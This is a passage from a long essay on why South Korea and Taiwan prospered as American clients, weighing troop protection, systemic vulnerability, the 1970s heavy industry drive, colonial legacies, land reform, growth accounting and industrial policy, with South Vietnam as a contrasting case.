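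Successful countries might instead have been more willing to let the troops stay. The Philippine legislature refused to renew the agreement on American bases in 1991, after decades of disappointing growth. But France grew quickly before it expelled American forces in the 1960s, and Thailand was growing before American forces left in the 1970s. Troop numbers from the 1950s alone also predict later growth, which is hard to explain if growth kept the troops in place.

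A more serious difficulty is that frontline states received aid, loans and diplomatic attention along with troops. Jones and Kane accept that troop numbers probably stand in for this wider American commitment. They controlled for aid, but they could not measure everything Washington did for an ally it was determined to keep.

Frontline states were also in danger. The United States sent most of its troops to places where it expected an attack, so a large deployment indicates a large threat as well as strong protection. If danger pushed governments to develop their economies, countries with many American troops would have grown faster even if the troops had done nothing for growth. Controlling for wars that happened does not remove the effect of danger, because a government can fear an invasion for decades without being invaded.

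### Rulers with no easy way out

Doner, Ritchie and Slater (2005), in *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States*, argue that danger, combined with two other pressures, led rulers to build developmental states. Most rulers would rather not build one if they can stay in power without it, because training capable officials is slow and expensive, and honest rules prevent rulers from rewarding friends.

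They call the condition that forces rulers to do it *systemic vulnerability*. Rulers face it when three things are true at once:

- an outside enemy threatens the state, so they need money for defence;
- the population is restive, so they need to give people something to keep them loyal;
- the country has few resources, so they cannot pay for either by selling oil or timber.

A ruler with an enemy, a restive population and no oil has to make the economy produce more, which takes officials who can plan, collect information from firms and check whether subsidised firms perform. With plenty of oil, the ruler could buy weapons instead, and without an enemy, the ruler could spend the army's budget on subsidies.

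Doner, Ritchie and Slater argue that popular pressure helped make the governments of South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore capable. Many scholars had credited these states' success to their freedom from such pressure. In Doner, Ritchie and Slater's account, the governments first won over the population with rural development and schooling, then promoted exports that needed many workers, and then moved into more advanced industries. At that last stage they could have tried to stay competitive by holding wages down, but they feared unrest, so they raised productivity instead.

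They compare these three countries with Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. In their view, none of the four combined a severe outside threat with a severe shortage of revenue, so their rulers could hold power with much less effort. Those governments protected property and kept prices fairly stable but built little beyond that. This would explain why the Philippines, which had American bases and protection but much less to fear, did not develop as South Korea did.

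The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only seven countries. South Korea and Taiwan also had other things in common, such as the bureaucracy they inherited from Japan, and Singapore's history does not help us separate the effects of these from the effects of vulnerability. It is also debatable how safe the other countries were. Thailand was close to the wars in Indochina and hosted 381,000 American troop-years. If Thailand was in danger too, the argument depends on it having had enough revenue to cope, which makes scarce revenue as important as danger.

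### Didn't aid remove the shortage?

Scarcity is also the weakest part of the argument as applied to South Korea and Taiwan. Both received so much aid that their governments were not short of resources in the same way as one that relied on its own taxes.

The objection helps explain the timing of South Korea's turn to exports. Rhee faced a dangerous enemy and a population angry enough to overthrow him in 1960, but aid paid for most of the country's imports. He therefore faced only two of the three pressures, and his government did not build a developmental state. The third, a shortage of money, became real only as aid fell after 1957 and reserves ran down in 1963. Park's government then turned to exports.

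Taiwan fits the theory less well. Falling aid helped bring about its 1958 exchange-rate reform, as the theory predicts. But its government was already building up agriculture and electricity in the early 1950s, when aid was most generous. Either something else led it to do so, or its rulers were already frightened enough by their recent loss of the mainland, even without a shortage of money.

Gray points out that South Vietnam also began as a fragile state with domestic unrest and a rival regime next door. It had even more aid, so Doner, Ritchie and Slater could say that its rulers never felt the shortage. But insurgency and then full-scale war made it nearly impossible to build institutions, so a threat can evidently be too close to help.

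### Nixon's withdrawal

A better test would be a country where the threat rose suddenly while its history and culture stayed the same. South Korea after 1969 is close to such a case.

North Korea had already become more aggressive. In January 1968, 31 of its soldiers crossed the border to assassinate Park and reached the edge of the presidential compound in Seoul. Two days later, North Korea's navy captured an American spy ship, the USS Pueblo. Then, in 1969, President Nixon announced that America's Asian allies would have to take the main responsibility for defending themselves.

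South Korean leaders expected an exemption because their soldiers were fighting beside the Americans in Vietnam, but in 1971 the United States pulled out 24,000 troops and three air force battalions, as Lane recounts in *Online Appendix for Manufacturing Revolutions*. Most of the American force remained, but nobody in Seoul could be sure for how long. Jimmy Carter renewed the fear when he took office committed to a further withdrawal.

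The South had no arms industry, while the North had spent the 1960s building one. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) argues that this crisis caused the *heavy and chemical industry drive*, which Park announced in January 1973, shortly after making himself dictator. The drive promoted six industries: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Planners took much of this list from Japan's earlier plans. Early attempts to make weapons had failed partly because Korean materials were not good enough, so planners concluded that they needed these industries before they could produce arms on a large scale. They also concluded that exports would let the new factories grow big enough to be efficient.

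The government's main tool was cheap credit. About half of all lending was subsidised "policy loans", with interest rates averaging 5 percentage points below ordinary ones. Favoured firms could also choose a five-year tax holiday or other tax relief, and they paid little or no duty on many imported materials and machines. The drive ended after Park's assassination in October 1979, when his successors began to remove these privileges.

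Park wanted heavy industry before the American withdrawal. He had sought a steel mill since 1961, but foreign lenders had repeatedly turned South Korea down. As late as 1969 the World Bank concluded that the country "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The crisis seems to have changed how much Park was prepared to spend on heavy industry, and it tied the choice of industries more closely to defence.

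### Did the drive work?

Lane compares industries that the drive targeted with other manufacturing industries, before and after it began. Economists call this a *difference-in-differences* design:

effect = (change in targeted industries) − (change in other industries)

Anything that affected all industries equally, such as a world recession, cancels out. The comparison is reliable only if the two groups would have grown at similar rates without the drive. They did grow at similar rates between 1967 and 1972, which is encouraging.

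Lane assembled two sets of data from Korean industrial surveys. One covers 278 narrowly defined industries from 1970 to 1986, 102 of them targeted. The other starts in 1967 but has only 88 industries, which are more broadly defined. The table gives the average difference between targeted and other industries after 1973, using Lane's preferred method.

| Outcome | Detailed data | Broader data |
|---|---|---|
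| Output | +128% | +77% |
| Employment | +64% | +31% |
| Output per worker | +17% | about +17% |
| Prices | −10% | −11% |

Suppose a targeted industry and another industry each produced 100 units in 1972. If the other industry's output rose to 300, the detailed estimate implies that the targeted industry's output rose to 684. Both datasets show a large rise in output, although the employment estimate in the broader data is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. An earlier version of the study, described by Lane in VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* (2017), put the extra output at 80 percent, so the estimated effect depends a lot on the data and method.

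During the inflation of the 1970s, prices in South Korea's targeted industries rose more slowly than in other industries. This is a good sign because protected industries often charge their customers more. Growth alone would be weaker evidence, since a government can always make an industry bigger by subsidising it.

The new industries also became stronger exporters. Lane counts a country as having a comparative advantage in a product if the product makes up a larger share of its exports than of world exports. The drive raised South Korea's chance of having this advantage in the new industries' products by about 11 percentage points. To check whether heavy industry was booming everywhere, Lane made the same comparison between industries in other countries and found no matching rise. The government had wanted heavy industry to supply half of South Korea's exports by 1980, and the share had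 passed half by 1983.

### The industries that bought the steel

A firm that makes steel tools could gain from the drive without receiving a cheap loan, because local steel would become cheaper and easier to get. Lane looked for such benefits using a 1970 table of what each industry bought from every other. Among industries outside the drive, those whose purchases from targeted industries were one percentage point higher as a share of their own output had about 4.4 percent more value added after 1973, and their prices were about half a percent lower.

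The effect on output is more convincing than the effect on prices, because prices in these industries had begun to fall relative to those in other industries before 1973. Exports from these industries also improved, but mostly in the 1980s, after the drive had ended.

Firms that sold materials to the targeted industries gained little. In the 2017 version of the study, Lane found that these suppliers shrank, and blamed the duty-free imports that let steelmakers and shipbuilders buy abroad instead. The 2025 version finds no clear effect on the suppliers' output.

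The targeted industries kept their lead in output after the subsidies ended, through 1986, the last year of the data. Between 1980 and 1986, factories in these industries also produced up to 6 percent more than other factories from the same labour and capital, depending on the measure. Lane finds signs that the industries learned from experience. The more an industry had produced in total, the lower its costs were, and this pattern was stronger in the targeted industries. Learning would explain why the benefits outlasted the cheap loans, though the pattern does not prove that experience lowered costs.

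### What happened to the economy as a whole?

Lane's design compares targeted industries with other industries, so it doesn't show whether the drive raised the country's total output. Suppose that with the drive, targeted industries produce 600 units and other industries produce 300. Without the drive, both groups might have produced 300, in which case the country gained 300 units. Or both might have produced 450, with the same workers and capital spread more evenly, in which case the country gained nothing. The comparison gives a gap of 300 units in both cases.

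Lane looked for signs that the drive took investment away from other industries. Investment in those industries rose during the 1970s, and it did not fall even in the most capital-intensive ones. The drive is therefore unlikely to have deprived them of much investment, but their investment could have risen faster if half the country's credit had not gone to policy loans.

The study also does not measure the drive's costs or its effect on the economy as a whole, as Lane acknowledges. Taxpayers and savers paid for the cheap loans, and the government might have spent the money on something better. Critics of the drive can therefore accept all Lane's estimates and still think that South Korea would have been richer without it.

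Lane tests statistically whether the drive helped the industries it targeted, but not whether the American withdrawal caused the drive, as the argument about fear claims. The evidence for that claim is the timing, the military uses of the chosen industries and the recollections of former officials. This evidence is good, but it comes from one country and one decision.

### How protection and fear could work together

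A government needs both some protection and some fear of losing it. A ruler gains no safety by building a stronger economy if the patron is certain to defend the country. If the patron is certain to stay away, the ruler has a strong reason to build one, but few people will invest in a country that is likely to be conquered.

Suppose a client facing invasion is certain to survive if its patron fights, but if it fights alone, it has a 10 percent chance of surviving with a weak economy and a 40 percent chance with a strong one.

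| Chance that the patron fights | Survival with a weak economy | Survival with a strong economy | Gain from building one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 70% | 73% | 82% | 9 points |
| 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

In the middle row, a strong economy noticeably improves the ruler's chances, and investors can still expect the country to survive. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why doubts about a patron could help growth when having no patron at all would not.

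South Korea in the 1950s was closer to the top row. Rhee had reason to think that Washington would not let his country fall, and aid covered the cost of his policies. In the early 1960s the troops stayed but aid shrank, and Park learned how easily the Americans could use it against him. Fear of running out of dollars led him to promote exports. When the Americans began to withdraw soldiers too in the 1970s, he responded by building up the steel, machinery and shipbuilding industries.

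Fear of losing the troops cannot explain the export boom of the 1960s, which began before Nixon took office. Fear alone cannot explain the drive of the 1970s either. South Korea needed foreign loans, imported machines and customers abroad, which it would have struggled to get if the Americans had left altogether. They withdrew part of their force over several years, which gave Park a warning and time to act on it.

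A frightened ruler would not necessarily use the time to build industry. Park also used the crisis to justify his dictatorship and secretly began work on a nuclear weapon.

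## How much was made at home?

Park could respond to the American withdrawal by building steelworks and shipyards because South Korea already had officials who could plan them and companies that could run them. Taiwan's government had similar people. Explanations of this ability usually start with Japanese rule and land reform, then turn to schooling, saving and government direction of industry. The United States contributed to most of these causes, although writers call them domestic to distinguish them from American aid and protection.

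### What Japan left behind

Kohli (1994) argues in *Where Do High Growth Political Economies Come From?* that South Korea's developmental state began as a colonial one. The Korean monarchy could hardly tax its landowners, who also controlled government offices. Between 1905 and 1908, as Japan took control, revenue from land rose by about 30 percent although the tax rate stayed the same. The colonial government had about 10,000 officials in 1910 and 87,552 in 1937, of whom 52,270 were Japanese. France ruled Vietnam, a colony of similar size, with about 3,000 French officials. Korea's police, who kept order and also made villages switch crops, grew from 6,222 in 1910 to more than 60,000 in 1941.

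The colonial government also worked closely with favoured companies. When its surveyors found large limestone deposits, it told cement makers in Japan where the deposits were and how much cement the government would need. After the Onoda company invested, the government ordered provincial governors to buy Onoda's cement for public works. By 1940 mining and manufacturing produced nearly 35 percent of Korea's output. Park's government later worked with companies in a similar way through its monthly export meetings.

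Kohli, drawing on the historian Bruce Cumings, argues that enough of this survived 1945 to matter in the 1960s, because the American occupation forces kept the colonial bureaucracy and police rather than risk a popular revolution. About 60 percent of the founders of South Korea's 50 largest business groups had been in business under Japanese rule. Park had trained at a Japanese military academy in Manchuria and admired the way Japan had modernised.

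Haggard, Kang and Moon (*Japanese Colonialism and Korean Development*, 1997) reply that Korea's economy grew less under Japanese rule than people often think, and that more changed afterwards. They also argue that capable officials are no use without political leaders who want growth, and that South Korea grew partly by reversing Japanese policy on land and schooling.

Several facts support them. More than half the colonial officials went home to Japan in 1945. Partition left most heavy industry in the North, although Kohli thinks the South kept more than half of all industry. The Korean War then wrecked many factories. Koreans ran 2,300 factories in 1937, but only about 160 had more than 50 workers. Kohli puts literacy at nearly 50 percent in 1945, which seems high. In *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Kim and Lee (2025) find that only 22 percent of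 primary-age children in the southern counties were at school in 1938.

Rhee's years are the biggest problem for Kohli's argument. Rhee had the colonial bureaucracy and police for twelve years, yet the economy grew slowly. Kohli accepts that South Korea could have stayed on that path, and says that Park chose to go back to the Japanese pattern. The colonial inheritance may well explain how Park's government could act so quickly once it had decided to promote exports, but it doesn't explain why the government made that decision.

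Another test of the colonial explanation is whether Japan's colonies were ahead of other countries' colonies. *Did It Really Help to be a Japanese Colony?* (Booth 2007) compares them with Southeast Asia in the late 1930s and finds no clear lead. Korea and Taiwan had more irrigation and higher rice yields, but in 1938 income per head was higher in the Philippines, then under American rule, than in either. Booth ranks the Philippines first or level with Taiwan, and Korea lower, on income, mortality and school enrolment combined. The Philippines also had 40,000 students in higher education, far more than Korea or Taiwan.

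Booth's comparison stops before the wartime factories and does not measure how well officials carried out orders, which is central to Kohli's case. But it shows that good colonial schools and incomes were not enough, since the Philippines later fell far behind. The evidence for a colonial contribution is better in Taiwan, where Wu's comparison with Fujian found a large income gap by 1938. Still, it is odd to call this inheritance domestic in either place, because Japan built it by force and, in South Korea, the Americans decided to keep it.

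### Who got the land

Before the reforms, many farmers in both countries rented their fields. More than 70 percent of Korean farm households were tenants in 1942. A 1948 survey in Taiwan found that rents averaged 56.8 percent of the harvest, and landlords could easily evict tenants because few contracts were in writing.

South Korea redistributed its land in two stages. Before the republic existed, the American military government and Korean officials transferred farmland that Japanese owners had left behind, which made up 29.6 percent of all tenanted land. A 1950 act then limited each farming household to about three hectares. The government bought the excess and the land of absentee owners with bonds payable over five years, and sold it to the tenants already farming it.

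Taiwan's reform had three phases:

- In 1949 the government capped rents at 37.5 percent of the harvest and required written contracts of at least six years.
- From 1951 it sold public land, most of it taken from departing Japanese owners and sugar companies. Buyers paid two and a half times the annual harvest, in crops, over ten years.
- From 1953 it broke up private estates. Landlords could keep about three hectares of average rice land, and the government compensated them with bonds and shares in state companies, both worth less than their official value.

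Historians have long treated these reforms as a foundation of Taiwan's boom. Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, tested this with records from about 250 townships. They could not simply compare townships with more and less redistribution, because these differed in other ways. For example, townships where the government broke up more estates already had more industry.

So they looked for differences in redistribution that were due as much as possible to chance. For the sale of public land, they used the share of each township's land that Japanese owners held in 1941. Small family farms worked this land much as they did other land, so its ownership should have affected later harvests only through the sale. For the break-up of estates, they compared townships with many holdings just above the three-hectare limit with townships that had many just below it.

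| Effect in the average township, 1950–61 | Sale of public land | Break-up of estates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of farmland transferred | 8% | 16% |
| Households owning all their land | +7.4 points | +23.7 points |
| Rice yield | +6.1% | no clear effect |
| Size of the median farm | little change | −0.3 hectares |

Rice yields rose by more than 40 percent over the period, and the sale of public land explains at most a sixth of the increase. Kim and Wang think the sale raised yields by freeing farmers from growing sugar cane. Cane takes a year and a half to mature, and many of the new owners planted a second rice crop instead.

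Breaking up the estates made farms smaller, and the median farm was only about half a hectare to begin with. The rice from what remained would have fed about two adults for a year, according to a corrected version of Kim and Wang's calculation. Their own figure is less than one adult, because they apply the calorie content of cooked rice, which is mostly water, to a harvest of uncooked rice. Enough rice for two adults was still too little for most families, and women in these townships moved into factory work, mainly in textiles.

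It seems less certain that women moved into factories than that yields failed to rise. When Kim and Wang add every available control, breaking up estates no longer has an effect on the kinds of work people did. Even with fewer controls, the effect was small compared with the national change. In the average township, farming's share of workers fell by 17 percentage points between 1950 and 1961, but industry's share rose by only one or two points, as most of the shift was into services.

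### Did land reform do more in South Korea?

Kim and Lee find larger benefits for farming in South Korea. They compare 125 counties, measuring each one's exposure to the reform by the share of its land that tenants farmed in the 1930s. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, rice yields grew about 5 percentage points more between 1933 and 1960.

They explain the gain by the way tenants paid their rent. Suppose extra weeding costs a farmer 70 won and produces 100 won of rice. An owner who does it gains 30 won. A tenant who must hand over half the crop would receive only 50 won and lose 20, so he doesn't do it. Economists call this forgone gain *Marshallian inefficiency*, after Alfred Marshall, and giving the tenant the land removes it.

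Most tenants in Taiwan paid a fixed amount of rice as rent rather than a share of the harvest. They kept anything extra they grew, so they already had as much reason to weed as an owner would. That may be why breaking up estates raised yields so little there, though the two studies also differ in method. The Korean comparison covers 27 years that included two wars, and other changes in heavily tenanted counties could explain part of the result.

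Schooling also improved slightly more in heavily tenanted counties. An extra 10 percentage points of tenancy went with 0.3 to 1 point more primary enrolment by 1955, though most of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. For secondary enrolment, the increase was 0.6 to 1.2 points. Tenants had farmed 61 percent of the land in the average county. If the pattern extends to counties with no tenants, the reform would account for about 4 points of the 39-point rise in primary enrolment and about a third of the growth in secondary schooling, where fees were a bigger obstacle for poor families.

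*Redistributive Land Reform and Structural Change in Japan, South Korea, and Taiwan* (İşcan 2018) contains the largest estimate of land reform's effect on employment. İşcan attributes at least half of the movement of workers out of farming after the reforms to the reforms themselves. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and Wang, who find that the sale of public land kept people in farming and that breaking up estates moved only some of them out. Part of the difference may be that Kim and Wang compare townships, which misses effects that reached all of Taiwan at once, such as cheaper food in the cities. The studies are closer on incomes. İşcan finds that the reforms did little to raise income per head, even though so many workers changed jobs.

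Land reform may have mattered more for politics than for harvests. Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025), in *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine*, find that between 1972 and 1980 the Kuomintang, Taiwan's ruling party, won more votes where more tenants had received land in 1953. People in these places were more hostile to opposition parties than people elsewhere, but no keener on free markets. They conclude that owning land had made farmers value stability. Doner, Ritchie and Slater expected frightened rulers to win over the countryside with measures like this. But the votes came some twenty years after the reform, so they are only indirect evidence about the 1950s, when the government most needed rural support.

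American officials wanted land reform for the same political reason. Communists were promising land to poor peasants all over Asia, and Washington hoped to act before they did. In Taiwan it paid for much of the programme through the Joint Commission on Rural Reconstruction, which the two governments ran together. Wolf Ladejinsky, an American economist who had helped to design Japan's land reform, appealed to Chiang Kai-shek to sell the state sugar company's land to its tenants. In 1952 the government ordered the sale, which was the part of the reform that raised yields.

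The more likely causes of Taiwan's better harvests also depended on American money. Farmers' use of chemical fertiliser rose from 0.235 tons per hectare in 1950 to 0.437 tons in 1961, and about $188 million of American aid paid for fertiliser. The joint commission helped spread better seeds, including a rice variety introduced in 1956 that yielded 10 to 20 percent more in trials. If Kim and Wang are right that land reform did little for yields, American aid explains more of Taiwan's farming success.

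### Growing by adding machines and workers

*Growth accounting* estimates how much of a country's growth came from having more capital and labour, and how much from using them better. Its basic equation is:

output growth = *a* × capital growth + (1 − *a*) × labour growth + productivity growth

Here *a* is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. Suppose *a* is 30 percent, and in one year capital grows by 10 percent, labour by 3 percent and output by 8 percent. Capital accounts for 3 points of the growth (0.3 × 10) and labour for 2.1 (0.7 × 3). The remaining 2.9 points are called *total factor productivity*, which includes better technology, better organisation and any errors in the other figures.

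Alwyn Young's 1995 article *The Tyranny of Numbers* applied this method to East Asia. Young counted a worker with more schooling as more labour, and used differences in pay to decide how much more. The table gives the results for the non-agricultural economies of South Korea and Taiwan between 1966 and 1990, in percentage points of growth a year.

| | Output growth | From capital | From labour | From productivity |
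|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan | 9.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

(Young also gives a lower productivity figure for Taiwan, 2.1, after correcting the way its national accounts measured government services.)

Productivity growth at these rates was good but not unusual, since several European and Latin American economies had done about as well. South Korea and Taiwan stood out for how fast they added capital and workers. A larger share of the population took jobs, and many people left farms for factories. The proportion of workers with at least some secondary education rose from about a quarter in 1966 to three-quarters in South Korea and two-thirds in Taiwan. Paul Krugman made the result famous in a 1994 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He compared East Asia's growth with the Soviet Union's and predicted that East Asia's would slow as fewer farmers were left to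 move and fewer children were left to send to school.

In 2002, Chang-Tai Hsieh checked these figures by estimating productivity growth from wages and the returns on capital instead of from quantities. If a country adds machines without using them better, each new machine should earn less than the last. Hsieh's estimate for South Korea was close to Young's, but his estimate for Taiwan was about one percentage point a year higher, which would make productivity responsible for more than a third of Taiwan's growth.

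A second dispute is about what the categories mean. Better technology makes new machines more profitable, so it causes some of the investment that growth accounting credits to capital. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, South Korea's productivity growth of 1.7 percent a year, with a capital share of 0.3, raises output by 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. The same calculation for Taiwan gives about 3.5 percent. Productivity then explains more of the growth than it does in Young's table, but still less than half in either country.

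Richard Nelson and Howard Pack further objected in 1999 that many governments had bought modern machinery and got little from it. They thought the hard part was learning to run unfamiliar factories well enough to make the next investment worthwhile. They would therefore count much of what Young calls accumulation as an achievement of Korean and Taiwanese managers and engineers.

Growth accounting does not separate domestic causes from foreign ones. When an American shop orders 10,000 shirts and a factory in Seoul buys sewing machines to make them, the method attributes the extra output to capital, whether the factory paid for the machines with its own profits, a Japanese loan or soldiers' wages from Vietnam.

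Schooling is the strongest case for a domestic cause of prosperity. American aid agencies spent very little on it in South Korea, yet primary enrolment in the southern counties had reached 61 percent by 1955, two years after a ruinous war and before the boom.

American aid paid for most of South Korea's investment in the mid-1950s, but by the late 1980s the country was saving more than a third of its income. Most of the increase came from growth, since people whose incomes are rising fast can save more without spending less. Policy also helped. In September 1965 the government raised the top interest rate on bank deposits from 15 to 30 percent, as American economists had recommended, and households put much more of their savings into banks.

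### Subsidies with conditions

Economists still had to explain why investment was so profitable in South Korea and Taiwan, and the debate turned to the role of government. Supporters of free markets pointed to realistic exchange rates, low inflation and openness to trade. Other scholars replied that the state had done far more than provide these conditions. In *Developmental States*, a sympathetic but critical survey, Haggard (2018) describes their work as a challenge to the standard view in both economics and political science.

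Alice Amsden's 1989 book *Asia's Next Giant* makes the case for South Korea's own role in its prosperity. Amsden argued that poor countries everywhere subsidised industry and usually got inefficient, protected firms, but South Korea's government made its support depend on performance. It gave cheap loans to companies that met export targets and cut off those that kept failing.

Companies paid attention to their export targets because the loan subsidy was large. At 1965 interest rates, a firm with 10 million won of export loans saved 1 million won a year, which it could lose by missing its targets. Exports were also a good test of a company's products, because thousands of foreign customers are harder to bribe than an official.

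Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) described a similar system in Taiwan, which relied more on state companies and import controls and less on giant private groups. In the 1950s officials decided that the island should make PVC plastic. They designed a plant, arranged American aid money for it and found a businessman, Y. C. Wang, to take it on. It grew into Formosa Plastics, one of the largest plastics makers in the world. The PVC plant is an example of what Wade calls *leading* the market, in which a government starts things that private firms would not have started. He distinguishes this from *following* the market, in which the government only helps with plans that firms already had.

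One success does not prove that the policy worked overall, because governments also back failures, and people write fewer books about those. Hong Kong is also a problem for Amsden and Wade's argument, since it grew about as fast with very little government direction.

In 1993 the World Bank published *The East Asian Miracle*, a study of eight economies. Japan's government had pushed for the study and helped to fund it. The study attributed the economies' success mostly to what it called the fundamentals: stable prices, high saving and widespread primary schooling. It accepted that promoting exports had helped, and that directed credit had sometimes worked in Japan and South Korea, where officials ran it like a contest with clear rules. But it concluded that promoting particular industries had mostly failed. Productivity had not grown clearly faster in the promoted industries, and the mix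 of industries was roughly what one would expect from each country's wages and capital.

Amsden, Wade and others thought these tests were too weak for such a firm conclusion. If steel from a promoted mill makes shipbuilders more productive, for instance, comparing steel with shipbuilding hides part of the benefit. Lane's later estimates for the heavy industry drive, which used much more detailed data, are also evidence against the Bank's conclusion. But they don't show that the drive was worth its cost, so the Bank's doubts about choosing industries remain.

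### Did investment come first?

Dani Rodrik argued in *Getting Interventions Right* (1995) that exports were at first too small to have started the boom. If exports are 2 percent of national output and double in two years, they add at most about one percentage point a year to growth, and less once the country has paid for imported materials. Rodrik thought an investment boom came first. The new factories needed foreign machines, and the country had to export more to pay for them.

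On this account, a *coordination failure* had held back investment: several projects would be profitable together, but none would be alone. Suppose a steel mill loses $10 million a year without a shipyard to buy its steel, and the shipyard loses $10 million a year without local steel. If both were built, each would earn $20 million, but neither investor wants to go first. A government can promise to cover the first investor's losses, and if both then build, it never has to pay. It can also build one of the plants itself. Rodrik argued that the Korean and Taiwanese governments solved the problem with credit, tax relief and state companies. Conditions were unusually favorable, because their people were well educated for such poor countries and incomes were fairly equal.

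Rodrik's argument about size is convincing for the first years of the boom, but the rest of his explanation fits South Korea less well. Its exports were doubling every two years from 1959, while investment rose mainly in the second half of the 1960s. Coordination also matters less when a firm can import what other local firms don't make, and Korean exporters imported a large part of their materials. His explanation fits the steelworks and petrochemical plants of the 1970s better than the earlier wig and shirt factories.

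Either way, the countries needed dollars. As aid declined, a government that wanted more investment had to replace it with exports or foreign loans, and lenders wanted to see exports. Even if investment drove growth, the exchange-rate reforms and American customers were necessary to sustain that investment.

### Where American and domestic causes meet

Taiwan's extra rice shows how hard it is to separate American contributions from domestic ones. American aid bought fertiliser, which was distributed by farmers' associations first set up under Japanese rule. Taiwanese farmers used it to grow rice on fields with Japanese-built irrigation. Without the aid, the harvest would have been smaller, but the same fertiliser would have produced much less rice on badly watered land, or if officials had sold it for their own profit.

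American money also helped create some of the ability that an account of Taiwan's growth would usually treat as domestic. The joint rural commission and Taiwan's aid council, which did much of the government's economic planning, used it to pay their staff far more than ordinary civil servants earned. That helped them recruit good engineers and economists, many of whom stayed in government after the aid ended.

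American aid did not have the same effect everywhere. Rhee had much the same civil service as Park and received more aid, but achieved less with it. South Vietnam, a weaker state, received even more and achieved less. Land reform also had different results in different places. Chiang Kai-shek's government had come from the mainland and owed Taiwan's landlords nothing, so it could take their land with little resistance. American advisers promoted similar reforms in the Philippines, but landowners there had enough political allies to weaken the law and then its enforcement.

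## Why did other heavily supported clients not prosper?

People study South Korea and Taiwan as American clients because the two countries became rich, so their success alone cannot show that patronage works. Suppose a great power heavily supports 20 poor countries and 5 become rich, while 5 of 20 similar countries become rich without its help. The support made no difference, but anyone who looked only at the rich clients would count five successes. This error, *selection bias*, comes from picking cases by their outcome.

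Two other groups of countries help to show how much American support mattered. Support was not enough to make a country rich if other clients received as much and stayed poor, and it was not always necessary if some countries became rich with little of it.

The comparison is harder because patrons often send the most help to the clients in the most trouble. A government may receive more aid because it is losing a war, for example. Heavily aided clients would then fail more often than others even if the aid did some good.

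### South Vietnam

Gray shows that the United States committed $115.7 billion (in 2011 dollars) of aid to South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. That was 27 percent of all American aid in those years, and more than South Korea and Taiwan together received over a longer period. South Vietnam's aid averaged about $5.3 billion a year, compared with $2.3 billion for South Korea. Most of the difference was military aid. South Vietnam's economic aid was only about 12 percent larger than South Korea's, although it went to fewer people over fewer years.

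South Vietnam was created when the Geneva Conference of 1954 divided Vietnam. Its first leader, Ngo Dinh Diem, had to settle about 900,000 refugees from the Communist North while French troops, technicians and money were leaving. He controlled little of the country. Armed religious sects dominated the Mekong Delta, and a crime syndicate ran Saigon, the capital. In the countryside many people still followed the Viet Minh, the Communist-led movement that had fought the French.

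American aid paid to resettle the refugees. Much of the rest arrived as commodities and surplus food, as in South Korea and Taiwan, but South Vietnam's aid imports were mainly consumer goods rather than machinery and raw materials. City life looked prosperous enough for *LIFE* magazine to call Diem a "Tough Miracle Man", but the country did not produce enough to sustain that standard of living without aid. Some projects were also doubtful, such as a railway that ran parallel to the coastal shipping lanes.

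Land was a worse problem. In the early 1960s only 23 percent of farming families in the government-held part of the Mekong Delta owned all the land they worked. The Viet Minh had capped rents and given land to poor peasant families in the areas it held. Diem's land law of October 1956 restored landlords' claims over hundreds of thousands of these families. It let landlords keep more than 100 hectares, at least thirty times the limit in South Korea and Taiwan. When the programme ended in 1961, it had helped only about one family in ten. Many of Diem's officials came from landowning families, so they were in charge of a reform that would hurt them.

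Diem tried to control the countryside by moving peasants into fortified villages called strategic hamlets. In Binh Duong province, 70 families went voluntarily and soldiers moved another 140 at gunpoint. Soldiers burned the old houses, but the insurgents infiltrated the new villages anyway, often with the residents' help.

As the insurgency grew, American officials moved money from imports to "pacification", the effort to win or keep control of the villages. They still spent far more on the fighting. In 1966 pacification received $600 million out of an American budget of $21 billion. Inflation rose, and economic policymaking collapsed after a coup removed Diem in 1963. Serious land reform came only in the early 1970s, and much of it legalised what the insurgents had already done. By then the Americans were withdrawing, and the economy that had grown up around their war was shrinking. North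 Vietnam conquered the South in 1975.

### War or a weak state?

One could argue that no country would have developed in the middle of the Vietnam War, whatever its patron did. If so, we can learn very little about patronage from South Vietnam.

Gray agrees that the war made growth all but impossible, but replies that the war itself needs explaining. South Korea and Taiwan also began with fragile governments and hostile Communist neighbours. Taiwan had an island-wide uprising in February 1947, and South Korea had two rebellions in 1948. Gray thinks their governments could put down these revolts and survive mainly because Japan had left them large bureaucracies and police forces, while French rule had barely reached Vietnam's villages. American officials who favoured helping the poor had also backed land reform in South Korea and Taiwan, but by Diem's time American officials cared more about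 making existing elites secure.

This reply is right that we cannot treat the war as bad luck, but it leaves out geography. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea has one short land border, which soldiers could guard from end to end. South Vietnam had long borders with Laos and Cambodia, and the North sent men and weapons across them. A better civil service would not have closed those routes. The insurgents' movement had also driven out the French, which gave them a prestige that rebels in South Korea and Taiwan lacked.

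The late 1950s are the best period for separating the two explanations, because South Vietnam built little industry even though the insurgency was still limited. But in those years South Korea under Rhee also depended on aid, kept its currency overvalued and exported almost nothing. Unlike South Vietnam, it had time to change course. If North Korea had conquered the South in 1960, historians might now describe Rhee's state much as they describe Diem's.

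In *South Korea and Taiwan's institutional capacity helped U.S. aid to be used* (2014), a short version of the argument, Gray concludes that other countries have little chance of repeating the two successes, even with generous aid. Vietnam's later history suggests that the colonial past was not a permanent obstacle. Its Communist government began market reforms in 1986, and the country has since grown quickly, with the United States as one of its main export markets. This growth came in peacetime and under a strong state, so it fits Gray's emphasis on capable government better than his pessimism about other countries.

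### One government, two results

Chiang Kai-shek's government was an American client both on the Chinese mainland and later on Taiwan. On the mainland it received about $2 billion in American grants and credits between Japan's defeat in 1945 and early 1949, but still lost the civil war. The same party and leader then presided over one of the fastest economic booms in history on Taiwan.

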